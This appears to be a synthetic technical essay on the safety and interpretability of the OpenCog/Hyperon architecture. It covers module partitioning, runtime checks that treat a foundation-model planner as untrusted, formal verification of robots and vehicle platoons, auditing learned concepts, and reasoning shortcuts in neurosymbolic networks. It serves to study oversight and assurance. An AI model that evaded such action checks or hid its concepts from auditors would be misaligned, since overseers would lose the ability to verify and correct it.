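### Separate memories and typed messages

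Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, sets out what a shared computer needs to give the same protection. Partitioning in space stops one program from changing another's code, private data or devices, and partitioning in time stops it from affecting when or for how long another program gets the processor. Each program should then behave the same whatever the others do, except for the effects of messages they are meant to exchange. Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a flight control function.

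Enforcing the separation in space need not be slow. Many processors have a unit that checks every memory access, and software can add similar checks to a program. Rushby cites an overhead of 4% for one such method.

In OpenCog, PLN, MOSES and ECAN would each get a private part of the AtomSpace and send one another messages of agreed types. When MOSES found a pattern in the porch deliveries, it might send PLN this:

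`(Pattern porch-safe (truth 0.9 0.5) (records 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10))`

Because the message type would require a list of records, PLN could detect any it had already counted. ECAN could no longer delete PLN's records. It could only send a request such as `(Forget record-37)`, which PLN could reject. A developer could then check for both of the earlier constructed failures by examining PLN's rules alone.

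Partitioning in time fits OpenCog less well. In the formal model of synergy, a stuck module may give its processing time to another, and fixed time slices prevent this.

Partitioning also doesn't prove anything about what the messages contain. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) uses assume-guarantee proofs for this, with separate guarantees for normal operation and for failures. A failure in one component must not cause a worse one in another, and no component should have to wait for another's reply. For example, PLN could request a pattern from MOSES but would have to continue if none arrived. Rushby considers the approach impractical for components with "strong or complex mutual interdependencies", a phrase that fits OpenCog's dependency tables well.

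Some interactions bypass the interfaces. Concorde's tyres normally affected the rest of the aircraft through the wheels and through heat, but a disintegrating tyre could also pierce a fuel tank. Rushby, in *Compositional Assurance*, warns of such overlooked interfaces, including interaction through the machinery that the software controls. A delivery robot might hide the ice from its perception module by holding a large parcel in front of its camera, even though the modules involved exchange no messages.

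Separation can itself be dangerous. An aircraft's thrust and pitch affect each other, but the autothrottle controlled thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, and in turbulence each repeatedly disturbed what the other was controlling. Manufacturers added complicated modes to compensate. Rushby argues that such modes helped cause the confusion between pilots and automation behind a number of accidents, and he saw shared computers as the best hope of coordinating the controls properly. For the same reason, a partition that delayed information about ice passing between modules could make the delivery robot less safe.

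### Protecting records from forgetting

A much smaller change would fix the case of the 30 forgotten records. The robot's memory held 100 records, 40 of them of harmful actions. If the developers forbid ECAN to delete any of those 40, it can still forget up to 30 of the harmless ones, but this can only lower PLN's estimate that leaving the parcel is harmless. That estimate then stays between 0.66 and 0.78, instead of reaching as high as 0.92. Since the goal system requires 0.85, a developer can prove that forgetting alone will never make the robot leave the parcel.

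This protection barely affects the other modules, because ECAN still allocates attention. But it skews the evidence. If ECAN eventually forgets two thirds of the harmless records in each category, the estimate falls to about 0.63, and the robot starts to refuse actions it would accept based on its full history.

Protected totals avoid this. The system would keep four numbers: 45 harmless and 5 harmful routine actions, and 15 harmless and 35 harmful non-routine ones. PLN's estimate would then stay at 0.78 whichever records ECAN deleted. However, the totals only cover categories that somebody chose beforehand, so they can't show how many of the harmful actions took place on ice. The system also has to recognise harm in time, because if a complaint arrives a week after a delivery, ECAN may already have deleted the record.

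Protection from forgetting doesn't prevent other kinds of interference either. Suppose concept formation redraws the category "routine" so that the five harmful routine actions no longer belong to it. All 45 remaining routine actions were harmless, and so were 15 of the 55 non-routine ones, so PLN's estimate becomes

`0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15/55 = 0.855`

The robot now leaves the parcel, although every record is still in memory. To rule this out, the developers would also have to keep the meaning of "routine" from changing, and concept formation would then help PLN less.

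### Types and access rights

MeTTa already lets a programmer declare what types of Atom a function accepts, and the interpreter reports an error if a program applies the function to anything else. These declarations are optional, though, and they describe Atoms rather than modules. MeTTa's commands for adding and removing Atoms specify a space and an Atom but not which module issued the command, so a type declaration alone cannot express the rule "only PLN may delete this record".

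Type checks also rule out only some kinds of error. Wu and colleagues still needed separate proofs to rule out division by zero in the verified hash map.

Rholang, a language for programs that run at the same time, comes closer to access rights. A Rholang program can create a private channel that other programs can use only if they have received its name. If all deletions had to go through such a channel and only PLN had the name, ECAN could not delete anything directly. In their Hyperon paper, Goertzel and colleagues discuss compiling MeTTa to Rholang to run programs quickly and securely on decentralised networks. That would provide private channels, but developers would still have to decide which module gets which channel, and prevent MeTTa programs that rewrite other programs from changing those decisions.

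Access rights would have little effect on planned exchanges, since the developers can grant a right for each one. But they would block unplanned help, such as a learning module improving another module's procedures in a way the developers never considered.

### Rechecking the rules after each change

Developers could run Spera's check on the whole set of rules before the system uses a new rule. Removing a rule never makes a safe set unsafe, so developers can also test new rules in batches. If a batch of 1,000 new rules passes, each is safe to add. If it fails, the system can find the rule that first causes the problem by repeatedly halving the batch, which takes about ten more checks.

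The modules can still share what they learn, with a short delay. If a batch runs once a second, PLN waits up to a second to use a rule from MOSES. That delay hardly matters for planning tomorrow's route, but it could matter when the robot is already sliding.

Spera also shows how to find the single items that the system could safely acquire next. The developers could use the same kind of search to find out when a robot is one item away from entering empty houses. In the worst case, the search needs one full check per item, or about 16 trillion operations in the earlier example with a million items, so it would be better to run it overnight than before every decision.

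None of this would detect the effect of forgotten records, which still needs a remedy of its own.

### A check before the robot acts

Developers could instead leave the modules free to interact and put one separately verified program between them and the robot's motors. This program can be short because it doesn't need to know how the system reached its decision.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, designed such a check for a robot that repairs equipment on the Moon. A foundation model, a large neural network trained for general use, writes the plans, and the check treats it as untrusted. The robot can take reversible actions on the planner's assumptions, but it must confirm every precondition before taking an irreversible one, using the set of measurements that requires the fewest resources. Neither the planner nor the inventory record, which may be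 wrong, can write to the store of confirmed facts.

In one mission, the robot needs a working power module from a live unit. Removing the module permanently damages the connector, so the robot has to ask Earth for approval, which takes about five minutes. While it waits, it removes the failed module from the other unit, because that step is reversible.

With accurate measurements, the robot took no hazardous action in 21,000 simulated trials. When it followed a rule that let it act on unconfirmed assumptions, it took a hazardous action in 7% of those trials. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times when the robot confirmed the preconditions of every action. Most of the time added by checking every action therefore went to actions that the robot could have undone.

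A similar check would stop all three constructed failures in OpenCog if it kept its own log of deliveries that no other module could change. It would calculate 0.78 for the parcel and refuse. It would count each of the ten porch deliveries once, even if MOSES found the same pattern many times. It would also refuse to open a customer's door without a request on file, whichever modules had contributed to the plan.

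The guarantee depends on the list of actions and preconditions. Huang and colleagues' domain has only two irreversible operations, whereas a general intelligence might have thousands. MOSES may also produce a procedure as a series of motor movements, in which case the check must identify opening the gripper above a doorstep as leaving a parcel. It is even harder to write rules against harm that comes from many small permitted actions or from what the robot tells people. A language model could judge such cases, but there would be no proof that its judgments were correct.

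*GURU* (2026) describes a related design for engineering work, in which a rules engine checks typed records, including their units, before each consequential action. A good score on one requirement cannot compensate for a violation of another. The rules can also improve the work. Removing them from a system that builds grids for fluid simulations reduced its capture of the thin layer next to a surface by 13 percentage points. The complete check for controlling a small nuclear reactor is still a research target.

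### Verified decisions in a vehicle platoon

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues have gone further and verified the program that makes the decisions. Their main example is a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle with a human driver.

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) gave each vehicle an agent with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Ordinary control software handles speed and steering. A layer between the two turns the software's continuous measurements into simple beliefs, such as "the lane change is complete", and turns the agent's decisions into commands. This narrow interface lets the team examine the decisions without modelling every movement of the wheels.

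They used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, on the code that actually controls the vehicles. They proved, for example, that a vehicle never starts to join the platoon if it never believes the leader has agreed, and never switches on automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. This took around 12 hours. Checking the whole platoon this way was not feasible, so they built a simpler model of the leader and three other vehicles to verify timing. In that model, joining always takes between 50 and 90 seconds, and each property took less than three seconds to check.

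The two sets of results combine because no requirement mixes beliefs with deadlines. The proofs also depend on the speed and steering controllers, which the team did not verify, and on a timing model that assumes vehicles always adjust their spacing on time and the leader handles one request at a time. Most importantly, the proofs about the agent concern its beliefs, so if a faulty sensor makes a vehicle believe that it is close enough, the agent will switch on the steering and still satisfy the proven requirement.

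The checker also could no longer verify any property once the team added two procedures for dealing with delayed messages. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) had already noted that checking a program's actual runs is usually much slower than checking a model of it. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, verified the spatial aspects separately too. OpenCog would be far harder to verify this way, because people wrote the platoon's plans in advance, whereas MOSES keeps writing new ones.

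A direct successor, *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025), verifies much less of the robot's behaviour. It leaves navigation to unverified software and adds a small agent that stops a nuclear inspection robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. The paper proves that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped, but sets no time limit. The agent's only plan adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it has sent the command, so the proof would hold even if the wheels kept turning.

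Benjumea and colleagues also verified a model of the program that passes on motion commands, showing that it replaces every command with zero speed once the safety agent requests a stop. In laboratory tests the robot stopped every time, including when people moved obstacles into its path. But the safety agent shares a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software, and stopping isn't always safe, such as when the robot is beside a hazard. The team doesn't claim a guarantee for the whole system.

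Related work in 2026 has not closed that gap. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Fisher and Dennis attended, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) presents a design that would let an inspector ask a robot why it can't go to a certain place. The agent would try out the instruction internally and report which rule prevents it. This would be useful for testing a verified agent, but the paper leaves building it to future work.

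### Starting from the accident

Every remedy so far requires knowing which records, messages or actions matter. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify them, including for accidents where no component fails.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury to a customer, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, commands and feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, not to give it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for what could cause each of these dangerous cases.

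For the command "leave the parcel", one dangerous case is a neighbour's icy path. The robot might give the command there because PLN's estimate is too high, and the estimate might be too high because ECAN has deleted records of harm. ECAN must therefore not delete a record of harm unless the totals survive, a requirement that its original specification lacked. A developer can now check ECAN against this requirement without examining the rest of the system.

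STPA doesn't itself block any exchange between modules, though the requirements it leads to may. Its main drawback is the time it takes people. With four questions per command, five commands make 20 cases to consider, but a robot that has learned 1,000 procedures has 4,000. Analysts can also list only the problems they think of, so developers get a list of what to prove but no proof that the list is complete.

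### Does safety cost synergy?

Safety and synergy do not always trade off against each other. Keeping the aircraft's controls apart, for example, made it harder to fly safely. The lunar robot shows that the loss of synergy also depends on where the developers put the check. A check on actions leaves the modules free to help each other, whereas strict partitions interfere with much of that help.

Even behind narrow interfaces, some forms of help should survive. These are the likely effects on five of them:

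| Help | With typed messages only |
|---|---|
| MOSES gives PLN a new pattern | Survives as one message with a list of records |
| Concept formation shortens PLN's inferences | Survives if a concept keeps its meaning until the inference ends |
| ECAN narrows PLN's search | Survives as a ranking, which may be slightly out of date |
| PLN scores MOSES's candidate programs | Survives but becomes slow with thousands of requests |
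| MOSES continues PLN's unfinished reasoning | Needs so much of PLN's internal state that the interface is no longer narrow |

OpenCog's published experiments mostly used exchanges that could pass through a narrow interface. In the gene study, MOSES gave PLN finished patterns, and in the noisy smokes problem, PLN and ECAN influenced each other mainly through importance values. Neither experiment measured the benefit of sharing unfinished work, so there is the least evidence for the kind of help that narrow interfaces would damage most.

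Developers could measure the loss by adding a version with typed messages to the test of mutual help outlined earlier. Suppose the modules solve 50 of 100 tasks with no exchange, 66 with typed messages and 70 with a fully shared memory. Typed messages would then preserve 16 of the 20 extra tasks solved through cooperation. Developers should also count harmful actions in each version, since a partition might increase them. They could also repeat the smokes experiment with 50 or 500 inference steps between rounds of ECAN instead of five. If PLN still reached the right conclusions about as quickly, it would not need constant access to a shared memory to benefit from ECAN.

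If typed messages preserved only two of the 20 tasks, the developers would have to choose between synergy and checking the modules separately. They could still put a check before each action, but only for harms they can describe well enough for the check to detect.

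## How much of OpenCog's knowledge a person can read

A person who could read what the robot knows and why it is about to act might notice a danger that nobody had described in advance. OpenCog looks well suited to this because much of its knowledge consists of labelled Atoms that a developer can look up.

### What the designers left open to inspection

Goertzel and colleagues wanted Hyperon to support uses in which all knowledge, including reasoning rules and procedures, is "introspectable and rewritable". This was one of their reasons for creating MeTTa. Rules written in Python would sit outside the AtomSpace, where PLN could not reason about them, whereas a rule written in MeTTa is an Atom that anyone can search for. Suppose the robot's memory defines when it must stop:

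`(= (must-stop $x) (and (moving $x) (near $x obstacle)))`

A developer can then ask for the rule itself:

`(match &self (= (must-stop $x) $condition) (Rule $condition))`

The answer contains the full condition, that the robot is moving and near an obstacle. According to *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021), developers write in MeTTa, the same language that Hyperon's algorithms use internally. The developer therefore reads the rule the system uses rather than a summary produced afterwards.

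OpenCog's designers mainly wanted the system to be able to examine itself. PLN and the pattern miner take Atoms as input, so they can study the system's own rules and history. A structure that suits a search program may be hard for a person to follow. Goertzel and colleagues say of Hyperon and CogPrime that "fully understanding them is a work in progress for all of us".

According to *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Goertzel also co-wrote a 2016 article that called for transparency about the purpose and means of advanced AI systems. But a system's published aims and source code don't show what it has learned since it started running.

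### One conclusion as an auditor would see it

Suppose the robot's goal system requires a 0.75 probability of harmlessness. The robot leaves the parcel with the neighbour, who slips on the ice while fetching it. An auditor opens the AtomSpace to find out why the robot acted:

| Item | What the auditor reads |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | `(Inheritance candidate harmless)`, strength 0.78, confidence 0.72 |
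| First premise | `(Inheritance candidate routine)`, strength 0.8, confidence 0.8 |
| Second premise | `(Inheritance routine harmless)`, strength 0.9, confidence 0.9 |
| Overall shares | 0.5 of past actions were routine and 0.6 were harmless |
| Procedure from MOSES | `and(neighbour_home not(raining))` |
| Short-term importance | `leave-parcel` 77.6, `neighbour` 68, `icy-path` 34.4 |

The auditor can repeat PLN's calculation and get 0.78. They can also change a premise and recalculate, and would get 0.84 if the action were 90% likely to count as routine. The procedure is short enough to read because MOSES has reduced it to normal form. The importance values offer a clue to the accident, because `icy-path` was below the 50 it needed to enter the attentional focus and is not among the premises.

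But these are the values at the time of the audit. Suppose five complaints arrive after the decision, all about routine actions that the log had marked harmless. The second premise falls to 0.8 and the overall share of harmless actions to 0.55, so the formula now gives 0.70. If PLN has not yet updated its conclusion, the auditor finds 0.78 next to premises that imply 0.70. PLN's trail names the Atoms behind a conclusion, but the auditor also needs their old values to tell whether PLN miscalculated or the premises changed later. The system would have to save a dated copy of the premises with each important decision.

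### Labels and meanings

Every row of that table contains English words, and the auditor's understanding depends on them. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers against this reliance. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his central example, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumes what they have yet to show. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands something.

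He applied the same test to stored knowledge. Some programs recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that the first node contains nothing but a suggestive name. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". Ireson-Paine notes that McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself.

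The robot's memory can take the same test. Suppose a developer renames `harmless` to `G0025` everywhere, including in the goal system. PLN still calculates 0.78 and the robot still leaves the parcel, because no formula depends on how a name is spelt. The system still knows these things about G0025:

- 60 of its 100 past actions were G0025.
- 45 of its 50 routine actions were G0025.
- It may act only if the action is at least 75% likely to be G0025.

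None of this concerns injury, and it would all still hold if G0025 meant "finished on time". To learn more, the auditor has to find out what marks an action as G0025. Suppose a small program does so whenever no complaint arrives within 24 hours. G0025 then means "no complaint within a day", and a neighbour who slips and tells nobody counts as unharmed. The English label "harmless" made this harder to notice, because readers fill in the rest of its meaning from their own knowledge.

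In MeTTa, a label can be misleading as well as empty. Adam Vandervorst, a co-author of the Hyperon paper, starts from a line that defines the successor of a number:

`(= (succ $x) (S $x))`

With different names, it becomes:

`(If (Has $money) (make $money))`

Vandervorst says that this kind of renaming "loses all intent of the original statement", and Hyperon can add such renamings while it is running. A name can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In another of his examples, a developer used a comma to mean a pair, but a later version of `match` gave the comma a special meaning and broke the developer's code.

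OpenCog's designers have a partial answer to McDermott. They intend PLN to base its knowledge on the system's own observations, and they want Hyperon to learn links between Atoms and neural networks. After seeing many labelled pictures of cats, the system would connect the Atom `cat` to a combination of neurons in its visual network. A developer could then rename the Atom and the system would still pick out cats, because the Atom's meaning would not depend on its label. The same could work for ice, but it is much harder for `harmless`, since harm may be invisible or happen later. This approach also makes auditing harder, because part of an Atom's meaning lies in a neural network, where the auditor cannot simply look it up.

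### Concepts spread across many Atoms

Some concepts in CogPrime need not have their own Atom. Goertzel calls the design's memory "glocal", a blend of "global" and "local", and *Glocal memory* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2010) presents this as a critical design principle for artificial minds. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) uses the actress Jennifer Aniston as an example. OpenCog can represent her both as a single node and as a pattern of activity across many Atoms that tends to re-form after being disturbed.

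Suppose the delivery robot has strong Hebbian links between `leave-outside`, `ground-floor`, `lives-alone`, `never-replied` and `running-late`. Whenever it is late and reaches the door of a ground-floor customer who lives alone and has never replied, importance spreads among these five Atoms, and the robot tends to leave the parcel in the rain. In effect, the robot has a concept of "customer who won't complain". But no Atom has that name, and each of the five looks harmless on its own. Even in a memory of only 1,000 Atoms, an auditor who tried every combination of five would have to check about eight trillion groups.

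Map formation can make this pattern easier to find by creating a single new Atom for the whole group. Goertzel thinks an intelligent system must recognise large-scale patterns in itself and store them as local items of knowledge. Importance can also spread from the new Atom to the five Atoms in the group and bring back the original pattern.

The auditor can now inspect the group, though the new Atom may have an uninformative name like G0026. Deleting this Atom would not stop the robot's habit, because the links between its five members would remain. If the robot's later experience weakens the links to `ground-floor`, the Atom may still list five members when only four take part. Auditors could run a pattern miner themselves to look for groups of Atoms that are active before complaints, but this would find only patterns that have already led to a recorded complaint.

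### Explanations too long to read

The parcel decision took one step of deduction. Suppose instead that a conclusion depends on two premises, each of those depends on two more, and so on for ten levels. The full explanation would have 1,023 steps and 1,024 starting premises, and reading it at a minute per step would take about 17 hours. A trail limited to the 20 entries nearest the conclusion would cover the first three levels of premises and six of the 16 premises on the fourth.

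Software can do much of this work. It can recalculate all 1,023 steps almost instantly, leaving a person to judge the premises. It can also rank the premises by how much they affect the answer. In the parcel case, raising the candidate's chance of being routine by 0.1 raises the answer by 0.06, while the same change in the overall share of harmless actions raises it by 0.04. The auditor could read the twenty most influential premises and skip the rest, but would then miss an error that came from hundreds of slightly biased premises, each with too little influence to rank in the top twenty.

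New concepts can shorten explanations as well as inferences. For example, the concept `slippery-path` might replace six steps about frost, rain and paving. The auditor then has less to read, but must find out what the concept included on the day of the accident.

A person could not practically read the whole memory. Goertzel and colleagues tested a prototype of their distributed AtomSpace with 300 million Atoms. Reading one Atom per second without a break would take nine and a half years, and the designers want to store at least as much information as large language models take in.

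### Neural networks inside the memory

Hyperon also makes some of its least readable parts look like ordinary memory. Developers can wrap a neural network so that MeTTa treats it as a store of Atoms. Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) explains that the same pattern-matching queries work on this "Neural Space" as on the AtomSpace. The robot might ask its vision network about the neighbour's path:

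`(match &vision (Surface neighbour-path $x) $x)`

The answer `dry` looks just like a fact from the AtomSpace, but it comes from a calculation over perhaps millions of numerical weights, whereas a stored fact may have a truth value and a trail. Vandervorst makes a similar point about all functions from outside MeTTa, which range from simple arithmetic to entire neural networks. A developer can query a MeTTa definition to see how many inputs a function takes, but for an outside function, somebody has to write that description by hand. McDermott's warning about names applies to that description too.

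This could affect the judgements an auditor most wants to understand. Goertzel and colleagues suggest giving Hyperon a language model trained to imitate human ethical judgements, which the system would consult when considering an action. They also say tools like PLN must verify the model's answers, because people may try to manipulate it. Even so, an explanation of why an action counted as harmless might end with the language model's answer.

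If every trail recorded which premises came from a neural network, the wrapper would let auditors see where the readable explanation stops and which answers to test by experiment.

Some of the memory may also be deliberately unreadable. The designers plan to let MeTTa programs "seal" a term against outside probes, so that information doesn't leak when Hyperon runs on other people's computers. Sealing is sensible for a customer's door code, but an auditor would need access rights that other programs lack.

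### Why one Atom and not another

Even a complete trail lists only what PLN used, but the auditor of the parcel decision also wants to know why PLN did not use `icy-path`. The Atom stores only the current value of its importance, 34.4, so the auditor cannot see how it reached that value or what would have raised it further.

An Atom's contents may not explain why it entered the attentional focus. In a message to the OpenCog mailing list, Goertzel (2017) proposed an experiment in which the system would read ten articles about insects and five about poisons, none of them about insecticide. He expected Atoms related to insecticide to enter the attentional focus anyway. If they did, the cause would be what the system had been reading, and nothing written on those Atoms would show it.

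The system could log every transfer of importance, but the log would grow quickly. If 10,000 Atoms each sent importance to 20 others, a single round would add 200,000 entries. An experiment may be more useful than reading the log. With a saved copy of the memory, the auditor could raise the importance of `icy-path` to 50 and run the decision again. If the robot then kept the parcel, low importance was at least part of the cause of its original decision.

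### The 2013 debate about transparency

Many AI researchers have long regarded logic as the more transparent approach. Luke Muehlhauser summarised their reasoning in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but people have more ways to verify it if they can also see how it works. However, many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. This suggests investing more in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque ones clearer, which would favour a project like OpenCog.

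Muehlhauser quotes Julia Galliers's 1988 argument for logic. She argued that when a theory consists of logical axioms, each axiom has a precise meaning, and anyone can examine how the axioms relate and what follows from them. In ordinary computer code, she said, the important properties are often implicit in the system as a whole, so nobody can study the effect of one part. PLN's formulas have the advantages she describes. But Goertzel says in his 2012 overview that intelligence depends on structures that emerge across the whole knowledge base, so OpenCog still has the problem Galliers hoped logic would avoid.

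Muehlhauser also doubted the common view. He asked whether 100,000 logical rules would still be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 100,000 nodes. He noted that one can at least query the network for the probability of a particular statement, which is not always possible with a logical system. OpenCog's designers have a good reply, because PLN attaches a truth value to each statement it stores. This makes the system's beliefs easier to find, but it does not explain why the system holds them.

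Muehlhauser also wondered whether labels such as "logic-based" reliably predict transparency. OpenCog shows why they might not, since it combines logic with evolved programs, spreading activation and neural networks. He added that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no familiar human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. An AtomSpace full of concepts that the system invented could be just as hard to understand.

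Vandervorst's remaining question was how much transparency depends on the user interface. He gives the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which a US warship shot down partly because the ship's missile system had an unclear interface. He thinks better tools could make MeTTa much easier to read. An editor could show what each name currently refers to and mark functions as functions, whatever their names. This would have shown that the line about money defined the next number. But an auditor would still have had to open the program that applied the label "harmless" to learn that it meant "no complaint within a day".

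Developers could test how much auditors understand by planting faults in copies of the robot's memory. One group of auditors would see English labels and the other would see random names. Both would have the same tools and an hour for each fault. Some of the English labels should be wrong, as `harmless` was. If the first group found most of the ordinary faults but missed those behind wrong labels, the labels would be making them more confident than their understanding justified.

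## Neurosymbolic systems and neural networks compared for interpretability

"Interpretable" can mean three things. A person may be able to follow one decision, such as why a delivery robot left a parcel outside on Tuesday. They may be able to predict what the robot will do in a new case, such as a house with a guard dog. Or they may be able to find and correct a fault, so that the robot stops leaving parcels on ice. A person can have one of these abilities without another. A customer who has watched the robot for a year may predict its behavior well without knowing how it works, and a full record of Tuesday's decision may not help anyone predict what the robot will do at the house with the guard dog.

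Explicit symbols ought to help with all three. A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with symbols and rules. Typically a network turns an image into symbols, which is the weak point, and rules then turn the symbols into an answer. Hyperon would work this way wherever its Atoms get their meaning from a vision network.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Suppose a network looks at two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and passes a symbol for each to a rule. The rule is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if the symbols differ and 0 if they match. The developers train the system on final answers alone and never tell it which digit is in which image. The network could learn to read every digit inverted:

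| Digits in the images | Correct answer | Symbols from the network | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

All four answers are right and all eight symbols are wrong. With `⊕` for XOR, the two inversions cancel:

`(1 ⊕ a) ⊕ (1 ⊕ b) = a ⊕ b`

More data would not help, because the table already covers every case. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use this example to explain reasoning shortcuts, in which a system reaches right answers through symbols that don't mean what their names suggest. The rule itself is correct. If it added the digits instead, the shortcut would fail, because two zeros read as ones would give 2 instead of 0.

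One example is a self-driving car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights gets every stop right, but if the car stopped for a child, the explanation would be a nonexistent red light. If developers reused the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in emergencies, the ambulance would drive on during an emergency even with people in the road. The error surfaces only when a later task reuses the symbols (*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, 2026). A delivery robot whose network labels broken steps as ice would have the same problem once it was fitted with spiked wheels and allowed to cross ice.

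Shortcuts also weaken formal proofs, as a faulty sensor could in the vehicle platoon. A proof that the car always stops when the symbol `pedestrian` is true does not cover pedestrians the network labels as something else.

### How common shortcuts are

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts in three ways of joining neural networks to rules. DeepProbLog calculates answers with probabilistic logic, the Semantic Loss penalises a network during training for breaking the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks let statements be partly true.

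The first tasks were three-bit XOR and adding two handwritten digits, and the training data covered every combination. The team trained models with each method until 30 were nearly perfect. All of the XOR models had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of the addition models, depending on the method.

A network that takes in all three bits at once can map each of the eight combinations to any of the four that give the same answer. That allows 4⁸ = 65,536 mappings, only one of which identifies all three bits correctly every time.

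When the team made the networks process each input separately, the shortcuts disappeared from both tasks, but this partly depended on the number of bits. A single network that reads three bits separately can only invert all of them or none. Inverting all three changes the answer, so training rules it out. With two bits, the inversions cancel out and the shortcut survives.

The next task, adding digits from incomplete data, was harder. The networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. They already read each digit separately. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect:

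| Method | Answers, no remedy | Digits, no remedy | Digits, some concept labels | Digits, three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 96.2 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 47.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 98.5 |

The three remedies were direct labels for some concepts, a penalty when the system couldn't reconstruct the image from its symbols, and pressure to use all the symbols about equally. No single remedy was enough for any method.

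Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10, so a score near zero means that the networks consistently misclassify the digits. If a network has only swapped the digits' symbols, a developer can rename them afterwards, but renaming cannot separate two digits that were given the same symbol.

In another experiment, networks that learned sums and products together scored at least 98 on the digits, while those that learned only products scored between 38 and 78, and those that learned only sums scored 0.

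Even this remedy can leave more than one reading possible. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider a network that sees only two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, and learns both their sums and their products. They say that only the correct reading fits, but the network could swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, because order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication. Two more sums that they suggest elsewhere in the overview would rule out these swaps. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 determines the 5 and therefore the 4, and 5 + 3 = 8 then determines the 3 and therefore the 2.

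The 2023 experiments also included real driving scenes, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions:

| System | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| CBM-AUC, which replaces the rules with a weighted sum | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Labelling the concepts made DeepProbLog's symbols much more accurate but lowered its score on the actions by three points. Some of the labels were wrong, especially those for turning left.

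### Remedies and warnings since 2023

Direct labels remain the most straightforward remedy, but they take a lot of work to produce. In the worst case, a developer has to label every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have 2,097,152 combinations. The 2025 overview compares ten remedies, including direct labels. Researchers had tried direct labels and three of the others on the driving scenes, and none of the four prevented every shortcut.

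A few labelled examples can be enough for simpler images. If a system learns only that two digits add up to 10, nine pairs fit, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image of each digit to identify the right pair. This relies on all the 4s looking more like one another than like any other digit. Pedestrians vary far more, and labelled examples were among the remedies that fell short on the driving scenes.

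Developers can also add rules. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests this by adding sums such as 0 + 2 = 2 one at a time. If the network already reads 0 correctly, that sum forces it to read 2 correctly too. But *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) finds that extra knowledge helps only if it resolves an ambiguity that the answers leave. For example, adding more rules that treat pedestrians and red lights alike would not help a self-driving car tell them apart.

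Researchers can look for such ambiguities before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) tests whether more than one assignment of meanings satisfies the rules. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as XOR giving the same output when both inputs are inverted. A system that keeps inventing concepts, as OpenCog should, would need to repeat this check.

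If developers cannot remove a shortcut, they can at least try to lower the system's confidence in the affected symbols. A method called BEARS trains several networks, usually five to ten, to reach the right answers in different ways. In the driving example, the networks would give the same output for green lights but different outputs for which scenes contain pedestrians and which contain red lights. Averaging these outputs gives low confidence only for the ambiguous symbols.

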